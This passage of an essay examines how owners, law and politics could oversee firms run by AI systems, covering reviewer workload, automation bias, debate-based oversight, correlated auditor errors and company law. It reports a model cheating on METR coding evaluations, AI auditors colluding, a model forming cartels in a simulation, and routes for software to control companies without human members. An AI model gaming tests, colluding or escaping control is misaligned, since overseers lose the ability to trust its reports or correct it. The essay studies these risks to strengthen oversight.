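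Suppose 100 of the group's 400 employees check 5,000 decisions a day. Each checks 50, which leaves nearly ten minutes per decision in an eight-hour day. If output grows a thousandfold and the number of decisions grows in proportion, each reviewer must check 50,000 a day, at a little over half a second each. Decisions might grow more slowly than output, because an order for a thousand times as much steel is still one order. But a group with a thousand times as many plants would have far more repairs, deliveries and disputes to settle.

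Reviewers are often short of time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gives the example of people overseeing Gmail's spam protection, who have many cases to review on a tight schedule. Heavy workloads also make people less careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets 500. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the busy reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through. The comparison is illustrative, but AI companies describe the same problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic consider approval fatigue a core weakness of human review. Anthropic's data also suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their AI agents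 more often, so some people may learn which actions need their attention.

The group's staff would have plenty of information, since machines can record almost everything they do. But nearly all of it would come from the machines whose decisions the staff were checking.

Competence would probably decline, as it might for the haulage founder who reads only summaries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes that people regularly do their old tasks without AI to keep up their skills. This could work for choosing suppliers, but it would not help with a type of machine that no person has ever designed.

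Growth does not have to reduce the owner's authority. The owner can order a thousand plants to stop as easily as one, but stopping them would do more harm as more people came to depend on them.

### Checking one decision in a thousand

The staff could keep their ten minutes per decision by checking a random 5,000 of the 5,000,000. This works well for common faults. If the group overpays on 2 percent of its contracts, the sample will include about 100 overpaid contracts, and the staff can estimate the true rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. The accuracy depends on how many decisions they check and hardly at all on how many there are, which is why an opinion poll of a few thousand people can describe a large country.

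Random checks are almost useless against rare disasters. Suppose five of the day's decisions are disastrous, such as approving a motor that will catch fire after a year. Each has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the staff see at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. If the machines made five such decisions every day, it would take about 200 days on average for a reviewer to see one, and the machines would have made about 1,000 by then. For an even chance of seeing one on a given day, the staff would have to check about 650,000 decisions.

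People can do far better by reviewing the riskiest decisions first. The table assumes that an AI system picks the 5,000 decisions they review.

| How the group picks 5,000 decisions | Disasters reviewed, on average, out of 5 | Chance that staff review at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Flags that find each disaster half the time, independently | 2.5 | 97% |
| Flags that find all five half the time and otherwise none | 2.5 | 50% |
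| Flags that never recognise this kind of disaster | 0 | 0% |

Even mediocre flags are much better than choosing decisions to review at random, if the flags' misses are independent. But the staff then rely on whoever decides what counts as risky. If the group's own management system does the flagging, it will probably miss the disasters it failed to recognise when it made the decisions. In that case, the staff would have done slightly better by choosing at random.

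Simple rules depend less on the system's judgment. The staff could review every contract above $10 million, every plant closure and every irreversible step. Outsiders can check whether the group has followed such rules. The group might still avoid review by splitting a large purchase into small ones, perhaps only because small orders go through faster.

The staff can also test the flags by planting errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends doing this to find out whether people notice mistakes in an AI agent's work. The staff could plant 100 dangerous contracts, then count how many reach a reviewer and how many the reviewer rejects. They can plant only the kinds of disaster they have thought of, but spot checks of unflagged decisions would tell them much less. If they used 500 of their 5,000 daily checks on unflagged decisions, and the flags had missed all five disasters,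 they would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of seeing one.

### How well people check automated advice

Flagging a bad decision for review does not help if the reviewer approves it. People tend to follow automated advice despite evidence that it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. No patient's health depended on the answers, and few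 hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong so often. But radiologists would have even less reason to doubt a more accurate tool.

People also approve unwanted actions they can easily understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 Americans without software backgrounds to supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

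One group of people decided whether to approve each action, spending about eight seconds on each. They approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions, which were of seven kinds. For a second group, an AI model allowed eight routine actions and flagged the rest for people to decide. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, but the group still approved 46 percent of them.

A third group set rules in advance for when the agent could spend money, send information, delete things and read private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, rather than "allow" or "never". When the agent asked about an overreaching action, they approved it two thirds of the time. Overall, this group blocked about 40 percent of the overreach, compared with 60 percent for people who decided on every action. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

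Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Among people who decided on every action, 88 percent approved a phone call to the airport that nobody had requested, but only 35 percent let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. The participants had no real money or data at risk, and Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. Advance rules did poorly partly because of how people used them, since a rule of "never" blocked every action it covered.

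Reviewers do worse when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction meant extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice greatly improved their accuracy and wrong advice reduced it below their unaided level. An adviser can therefore raise a reviewer's average accuracy while making the reviewer worse at catching the adviser's mistakes. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is difficult to help people judge a system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

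Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was weak or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real work, whereas several of the studies that found it used paid online workers with little reason to be careful. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, researchers could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had received an AI system's report from notes by doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but it does not show how many wrong reports they would have caught. People can also ignore advice they are supposed to consider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a finding that judges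 in Kentucky changed their decisions after receiving a risk assessment tool, then gradually returned to their old habits.

Experienced buyers at the motor group would have an advantage over Yan's participants because they would be checking their own kind of work, with their employer's money at stake. They would lose that advantage as the decisions became harder to check. Green proposes requiring an organisation to show that its oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and letting the public review the evidence. The group could apply this by testing its reviewers with planted errors before it handed a type of decision to machines. If the reviewers caught only a third of the errors, the board would know not to rely on their review.

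### Judging by results

The owner could instead ignore individual decisions and look at profits, accidents and warranty claims. This takes little time, and hardly more as output grows. It also works well for some purposes, since she does not need to understand a motor's design to find out whether it still runs after a year.

Her measurements will always leave something out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them. They give the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test results, which might lead teachers to work harder at what the tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Some might cheat. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her pupils the answers to state tests to improve her rating.

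Suppose a human plant manager divides his day between making motors and maintaining the machines, and the plant's value to its owner is the hours he spends on each, multiplied together. On a fixed salary, he works eight hours and splits them evenly, as the owner asked, so the value is 4 × 4 = 16. The owner then offers him a bonus for each motor. He now works ten hours and spends nine and a half of them on motors. The plant makes more motors this month, but its value falls to 9.5 × 0.5 = 4.75.

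In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent chooses how much effort t to put into each task, at a personal cost C(t), and the effort brings the principal a benefit B(t). The principal sees only imperfect measurements x and pays a wage of α·x + β, where β is fixed pay and α is the reward for each measured result. If the agent both builds motors and does maintenance, but no measurement covers maintenance, the principal cannot reward maintenance, and a larger reward for motors draws the agent's attention away from it. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention. A fixed wage can be best even when the principal can measure output well, provided the agent will do some work without a bonus.

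An AI manager earns no wage, but training has a similar effect because developers reinforce behaviour that scores well. They cannot replace the scores with the equivalent of a fixed salary, since the system learns from the scores. The model also covers a case close to perfect alignment, where B = −C. The principal and the agent then want the same thing, and the best reward for measured results is zero. An owner with a well-aligned manager should therefore tell it what she wants and avoid tying it to a profit target.

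Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent and the rest to another. The group could have one AI system run the production line and a separate one, with no output target, maintain the machines. This might be easier with AI systems than with people, because the group could create another AI manager at little cost.

A June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed that cheating can make results misleading. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating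 than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

When METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours, when METR excluded those attempts, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

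METR knew that the model had cheated because people had written the tasks and knew what an honest solution looked like. The motor group's owner would often lack that knowledge. If a plant reported record output, she might not be able to tell whether it had improved its production method or changed what it counted as a finished motor. METR also warns that if later models seem to misbehave less often, they may just have become better at avoiding detection.

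OpenAI had a contractual right to review and approve METR's published report, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR asked readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. An outside auditor of the motor group would have similarly limited authority if the group could decide which findings to publish.

### Advisers who argue with each other

AI systems could read all five million decisions and explain the important ones to people. The owner would then have to decide whether to believe the explanations. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and they study how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones.

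If the owner asks the group why it bought the copper mine, she hears from only one adviser, who may be wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments that compared a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, with a debate between two AI systems that took opposite sides. Both people and AI models judged less accurately with the single adviser, and many human mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opposing system has a reason to point out what the other has obscured.

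In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be chance. When groups of people decided by weighted vote after a debate, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

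These results support debate, but individuals were still wrong in about 42 percent of cases after the debate, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. That error rate is far too high for decisions about copper mines. However, the participants were amateurs who read only a few short arguments, and a board with a week to question both sides might do much better.

AI judges gained less. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although the fall may have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, a strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic assessed its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three,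 the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. For the motor group, this suggests a short routine in which one AI system proposes a decision, another attacks it, and a person or a third system checks the attack. But Elasky and colleagues used problems with answers that a computer could verify, and the purchase of a copper mine has no such answer. They also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

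Debate is not always the best format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers resolve their disagreements together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3 percent on average but made two stronger judges slightly worse. An owner who understands little might therefore learn more from advisers who narrow down their disagreements, while an expert might prefer to watch them argue.

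Training AI systems through debate might also make them more honest. According to Carro and colleagues, recent work gives the first evidence that it reduces reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But they also cite experiments in which debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In earlier work summarised by Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Oversight succeeded less often in all four as the supervised system became stronger.

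Explanations can make oversight worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing doctors the reasons for an AI system's advice does not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more. Green raises the same concern about government algorithms. A clear explanation of why the group bought the mine would reassure the owner whether or not it gave the real reason.

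### Auditors with the same blind spots

The owner might hire ten AI auditors and act only when most of them agree. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) examined how much evidence such agreement provides by asking AI judges to choose the better of two answers and comparing their mistakes. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges together provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The ten main judges in the study had a correlation of about 0.21, so they provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges.

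The most capable models shared even more of their errors. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right at least 91 percent of the time. They made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Because their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the three models provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

Correlated errors could greatly weaken an audit. Suppose two auditors each miss 8 percent of the group's bad contracts. If their errors were independent, only 0.6 percent of the bad contracts would get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, about 4.8 percent would, so adding the second auditor would reduce the number of missed contracts by only about 40 percent.

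An AI auditor from a rival company may still miss the errors of the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers, but Hossain and colleagues found nearly as much overlap between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. Both studies and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. This weakens the hope that better AI systems will make better auditors, because the errors that remain may be ones that nobody else catches.

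Adding weaker models to a panel of strong ones can make its judgments more independent, but independence alone does not ensure accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six of the most capable ones, the panel's evidence rose from the equivalent of about 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority votes were still slightly less accurate than those of the three leading models from different companies.

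Besides having shared blind spots, auditors could deliberately collude with the systems they audit, much as Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in the vending simulation. An auditor would have less reason to collude if it gained from finding faults, or if another auditor might later recheck its work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that nobody should oversee work they benefit from, a rule the motor group would break if its own management system chose and paid for the auditors.

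The owner can test AI auditors as she would test human reviewers, on cases where people know the answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. The test is most informative about decisions that people can still work out. For other decisions, she has to assume that an auditor is as honest and accurate as it was on the cases she could check.

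### Powers that do not require understanding

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes between people "in the loop", who approve each decision, people "on the loop", who step in when something unusual happens, and people "over the loop", who set goals and review overall results. With five million decisions a day, the owner could only be over the loop, but she would still have several effective powers.

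She can stop a plant without understanding it if the group does not control the switch and she can do without the plant's output. She needs a reason to stop it, which can come from a simple measurement that does not depend on the group, such as a laboratory's test of the water downstream. She could also decide in advance that a plant must stop if the results are bad or fail to arrive.

The owner also needs little understanding to limit how much the group spends in a month, how much electricity it uses, how many robots it builds and which countries it operates in. A bank or an electricity company can enforce some of these limits without knowing what the money or power is for. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that restrictions can take the place of rewards, and that firms rely on restrictions most when an agent's work is hard to assess. The owner of an automated firm would often be in that position.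 But the limits have to concern things that people can count, such as megawatts, because somebody would have to recognise recklessness to enforce a ban on it.

Replacing the manager is harder than stopping it, because the owner may be no better at judging its successor. Replacement works best when she keeps several different systems ready and has someone other than those systems measure their performance.

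If she does not understand the group's decisions, she cannot judge whether the copper mine was a good purchase, correct a mistaken strategy, or distinguish slow damage from the normal drawbacks of growth. She can forbid the group to buy more mines, but she would not know what it should buy instead. Her powers would let her prevent harms she could name and measure in advance. To steer the group towards something better, she would have to trust the systems' information about what was possible.

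## Will law and politics still bind automated firms?

The law gives the owner the power to stop the motor group, limit it or replace its management. The public relies on the law even more, because most people own no part of the group. But legislators wrote company law for firms that people run, and few of its rules stop a person from signing whatever a machine recommends.

### Where company law requires a person

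Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where every member of a company's board must be a "natural person", meaning a human. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the board in charge of the company's business, but directors do not have to work out each decision themselves. The law fully protects them when they rely in good faith on reports from employees and carefully chosen experts. They can also agree to an action up to 60 days in advance and make it depend on some event. The motor group's board could agree to buy a copper mine if the price fell far enough within that time, and leave an AI system to watch the market.

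Britain has a looser rule under the *Companies Act 2006*, which requires a company to have at least one human director. Its other directors can be companies, but one company cannot be another's only director, according to the Act's official notes. Parliament has passed a rule requiring all directors to be human, but by August 2026 it was in force only for limited purposes. Since November 2025, anyone who acts as a director without first verifying their identity commits an offence, which makes it harder for a firm to register an invented person. An AI system is not a legal person in either place, so SKAI, which votes on the board of Kazakhstan's state fund, could not be a director.

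British directors must exercise independent judgment and reasonable care, skill and diligence, but they do not breach the duty of independent judgment when they act as the company's constitution authorises. If the constitution required directors to follow an AI system's advice, they might therefore satisfy that duty by following it, though they would still have to take reasonable care.

### What a director who only signs risks

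Lillian Pritchard was a director of her family's company in New Jersey. After her husband died, her sons took more than $10 million that the company was holding in trust. She knew nothing about it and had almost no part in the business. In *Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (1981), the Supreme Court of New Jersey mainly considered whether a director could be personally liable for such neglect. The court held her liable for the entire loss, according to *The Story of Francis v. United Jersey Bank* (2025), whose subtitle calls the result bad law.

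English judges have taken a similar view. Oliver Elliot's *Director Abdication Overview* quotes a judgment that a director who isn't prepared to learn about the company's finances should resign, and cannot defend herself by saying that nobody expected her to do anything. Directors who neglect their duties can be banned. In May 2026, a British director lost the right to help form or manage a company without a court's permission, according to the Insolvency Service's *Four-year ban for director who neglected duties*.

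Delaware law is more lenient toward directors. Shareholders who accuse directors of failing to oversee a company have to show bad faith, such as consciously ignoring a warning. These cases rarely get past the early stages. Columbia Law School's corporate law blog reports that a claim against Meta's directors in July 2025 was perhaps the first involving a public company to reach trial. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that, as of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risks.

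Matera (2026), in *Algorithmic Oversight*, expects the same standard to apply to AI. Directors would not have to understand the models, but they should know where the company uses them, who is responsible for them and how bad news would reach the board. If a monitoring system never raised an alarm, that alone would not prove that the directors acted in bad faith. The directors in the story about failing sensors, whose reports were all clean, might therefore have a good defence. But Matera also counts indirect warnings, such as a strangely constant rate of alerts or whistleblowers who contradict the system.

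Judges usually avoid second-guessing honest business decisions. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that directors who use AI tools deserve this deference only when the tools support their judgment instead of replacing it. If courts agreed, directors would run the greatest legal risk when they left the whole decision to a machine.

Even strict liability would not ensure that directors think for themselves. Suppose the motor group pays someone $200,000 a year to sign its papers, and she has a 1 percent chance each year of having to pay $10 million. Her expected loss is $100,000 a year, so she might take the job, especially if the group also insures her. Directors also owe their duties to the company, so if the machines' decisions are profitable but harm the neighbours, the company has little reason to sue the person who signed off on them.

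### Companies without members

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks a company could operate without any such person. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible American form of business. Its owners, called members, can run it under a private contract called an operating agreement. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, Bayern (2016) argues that such an agreement can give legal effect to whatever an algorithm decides.

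Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does what a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software and any machines it needs to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The software could then use the LLC to own property, sign contracts and sue. The software would not need to be intelligent, because the founder could hire a lawyer in advance to defend the LLC in court. The LLC would still have to obey the law, and the state could ask a court to dissolve it.

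Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left, since New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override the rest of a statute, and that New York's own law allows an LLC to survive for a time without members. Virginia's law also covers LLCs that have no members when they start. But legislators who allowed a temporary gap in membership may not have meant to let an LLC go without members permanently, so a court could reasonably side with Scherer.

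Bayern has other methods in case it does. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and leave both. Or an LLC could have 1,000 members who hardly know one another, with a rule that 990 must agree to any change. If the founder paid 20 of them to vote no, at most 980 could ever agree, so the members could not overrule the software.

A single state that allows companies to run without human control might be enough for them to operate across the US, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is registered to questions about who runs it. Bayern (2019) therefore concluded, in a post for Oxford's law faculty, that only a fundamental overhaul of business law would prevent such companies.

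The law professor Lynn LoPucki warns in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies controlled solely by software would do best at crime and terrorism, because the police could not imprison them and they could copy themselves. Software can lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. A company can change its legal home quickly, and states that compete for registrations have little reason to ask who controls it.

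LoPucki tested Delaware's rules by registering a corporation whose founding document gave it no board and named an LLC as its manager. The state granted the charter. He concluded that no human has to help manage a Delaware corporation, even though directors must be human, because the law lets the founding document give the board's powers to others. Registration is weaker evidence than a court ruling, but the text of the law supports his reading.

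Bayern leaves the overall dangers of these companies for another occasion, though he thinks fears of a robot takeover are a poor guide to what courts will do. LoPucki himself gives a reason to doubt that memberless companies are the main danger. Software that controlled a majority of a company's shares, he writes, could elect human directors, tell them what to do and replace any who refused. Dominating directors this way is illegal almost everywhere, but he considers it common and effective. A ban on memberless companies would therefore do little to stop software that could hire people to act for it.

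Changing its legal home also frees a firm from only some laws. If the motor group moved its registration abroad, different rules would determine who could manage it, but its plants would still need local planning permission and have to obey local pollution law. An online business could escape local law much more easily. A memberless company is a more serious problem, because nobody has the right to its profits or to replace its management. The argument that owners can direct firms they do not understand does not apply to such a company, since it has no owner.

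### What the rules on human oversight cover

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes further than company law by covering how people use an AI system as well as who holds a title. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a decision.

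The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, policing and running critical infrastructure, along with AI in some regulated products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for the products.

American rules are narrower. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone concerns the kind of decision Luna made in August, when it dismissed a shop worker in San Francisco. Illinois relies on an audit law, and audits can show how a system behaves but do not put a person in charge of its decisions.

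On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on AI, which no court can enforce. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It could improve the models that other firms buy, but it gives the public no say in how those firms use them.

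Most of the motor group's decisions would fall outside all these rules. In Europe, the AI Act would cover the system that chose its employees, but generally not the systems that set its prices, bought its copper mine or decided which eleven plants to close. Once the group had nobody left to hire or dismiss, the rules on employment would no longer apply. Shareholders would not usually make these decisions either. In Delaware, they vote on little beyond electing directors, changing the company's founding rules, approving mergers, selling nearly all its assets and closing it down.

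Other laws would still restrict what the group did. It could not legally fix prices with competitors or poison a river, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The public could therefore keep a good deal of control over an automated firm without putting anyone inside it, as long as inspectors could detect violations and the government was willing to punish them.

### Whose control the law protects

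Company law mainly protects owners. British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. They have to consider employees, the community and the environment, but only as part of that aim. Shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote, but people who live beside a plant have no vote in the company.

If the motor group's AI systems were well aligned and courts enforced every rule, its owner would keep control of it. But she could still close a town's only large employer, buy the surrounding land and fill it with machines. The town would have to rely on its government to stop her, so its protection would depend on whether the government still had reasons to listen to residents.

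Binder compares states with automated economies to petrostates, whose oil money lets rulers ignore their people. Rulers might be able to do the same once machines had replaced taxpayers and soldiers. A small country with automated factories could also have more firepower than a much larger one without them, so its rulers would not need a loyal population to defend it.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with the "resource curse", the tendency of some states rich in oil or minerals to neglect their people. Companies and governments now gain from investing in people who do productive work. If machines did that work, they argue, the powerful would have less reason to pay for schools, health and opportunities for everyone else.

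The comparison with oil is inexact. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40. If the government taxes everything at 30 percent, it collects 18 from workers and 12 from owners. If machines then did all the work and the whole 100 went to owners, the same tax rate would still raise 30, all of it from owners. The government would still depend on some of its citizens, and they could threaten to build their next factories abroad, whereas oil deposits can't be moved. The country would resemble a petrostate more closely if the government owned the factories.

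Norway is the usual counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and has remained a democracy with generous public services because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. Resource income therefore does not have to destroy a state's accountability. But Norwegians still do most of the country's other work and staff its police and army, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs its people for almost nothing.

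Voting rights give governments another reason to listen to people. Pensioners mostly do not work or fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. Governments' dependence on people has helped them win political rights, but it has not been the only way to win them. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men in 1918, at the end of a war that had required millions of them to serve, but New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers.

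An election binds a government only if those who control force accept the result. Today, a president who loses and refuses to leave needs soldiers, police and officials to help him, and many of them may refuse. If machines did those jobs and obeyed him, nobody could obstruct him by refusing to help. Citizens of an automated state could keep the right to vote for a long time, but they would depend more on their leaders' willingness to obey the law, or on machines that refused unlawful orders.

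### Five proposals

Each of the main proposals is meant to restore a different kind of influence. A firm could look for ways around any of them, and a rival state could make them expensive to keep.

| Proposal | Influence it would restore | How a firm might avoid it | How a rival state might weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory human approval | People's ability to refuse a decision inside the firm | Pay someone to approve everything, or split large decisions into small ones | Let its own firms act without waiting |
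| Registration and liability of AI agents | Injured people's ability to make someone pay | Run agents through a company with few assets | Register agents without checking who owns them |
| Broad capital ownership | Households' spending and shareholders' votes | Issue shares without votes, or pay no dividends | Attract new firms before the public can buy a share |
| Taxes on automated production | Public revenue, and spending by people who receive it | Report profits in another country | Offer lower taxes |
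| International limits | Governments' freedom to choose slower growth | Build in a country outside the agreement | Refuse to join, or cheat |

Mandatory approval would work best for a few large decisions, such as opening mines and closing plants. If it applied to every contract, it could produce empty oversight jobs like those in the fictional history. The motor group might escape a rule in company law by registering in another state, but if the rule were a condition of operating a plant in the country, the group would have to obey it or leave.

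A registration scheme has to connect each AI agent's actions to someone who can answer for them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The scheme would identify a human who is legally responsible. It would also sort AI systems into lasting units with stable goals, so that laws might influence the systems directly. Unlike the companies LoPucki fears, an A-corp would have human owners.

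Owners might still escape most of the cost. If an A-corp with $1 million in assets caused $50 million of damage and its owners had limited liability, the victims could be left with $49 million in uncompensated losses. Compulsory insurance would help, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the firm. Penalizing the AI system directly is less certain to work, because a fine deters a system only if its goals include keeping the A-corp's money.

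Broad ownership would replace some of the influence people lose when they stop earning wages. Suppose a public fund owned 10 percent of all automated firms and paid out half its income, while nearly everyone else reinvested almost everything. Like the owner who spent half her income, the fund would grow richer, but its share would fall to about 0.3 percent after a thousandfold expansion. Households could live very well on the fund's payments and still have almost no say in the economy. The fund could keep its influence if the law gave it new shares every year. Citizens would also need a way to direct its votes, or control would pass to whoever managed it.

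Taxes could pay for public services and household incomes, but they could also slow a firm's growth. If a firm would double every year by reinvesting all its profits, a 20 percent tax on those profits would lengthen its doubling time to 1.25 years. In ten years it would grow 256-fold, while an untaxed rival would grow 1,024-fold. Taxing only the money owners take out would avoid this problem, but it would raise nothing from an owner who reinvested everything.

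International limits would address the competition that puts a country at a disadvantage if it adopts the other measures. On Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, so it would grow 64-fold in ten years. One that reinvested everything and doubled every year would grow 1,024-fold and end up 16 times as large. A democracy might accept being poorer than its neighbour, but it would find it much harder to accept being able to produce only a sixteenth as many weapons.

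Binder thinks limits would be very hard to maintain. If one American state banned the robots, factories would move to a neighbouring state. Even a joint halt by America and China would fail unless they could also keep the technology from everyone else. He expects that some country would eventually break the limits. But that country would need time to catch up. If its automated industry began at 1 percent of the size of a rival's and doubled every year while the rival's stayed the same size, it would take more than six and a half years to match it. The mines, power stations and steelworks it needed would be hard to hide for that long. Other countries would probably find out, and would then have to agree on a response.

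All five proposals would be easier to win before full automation. Workers can still strike for a public fund, and governments still need people to staff their armies and tax offices. If citizens wait until they have lost this influence, they will have to persuade people who no longer need their labor and can therefore refuse them more easily.
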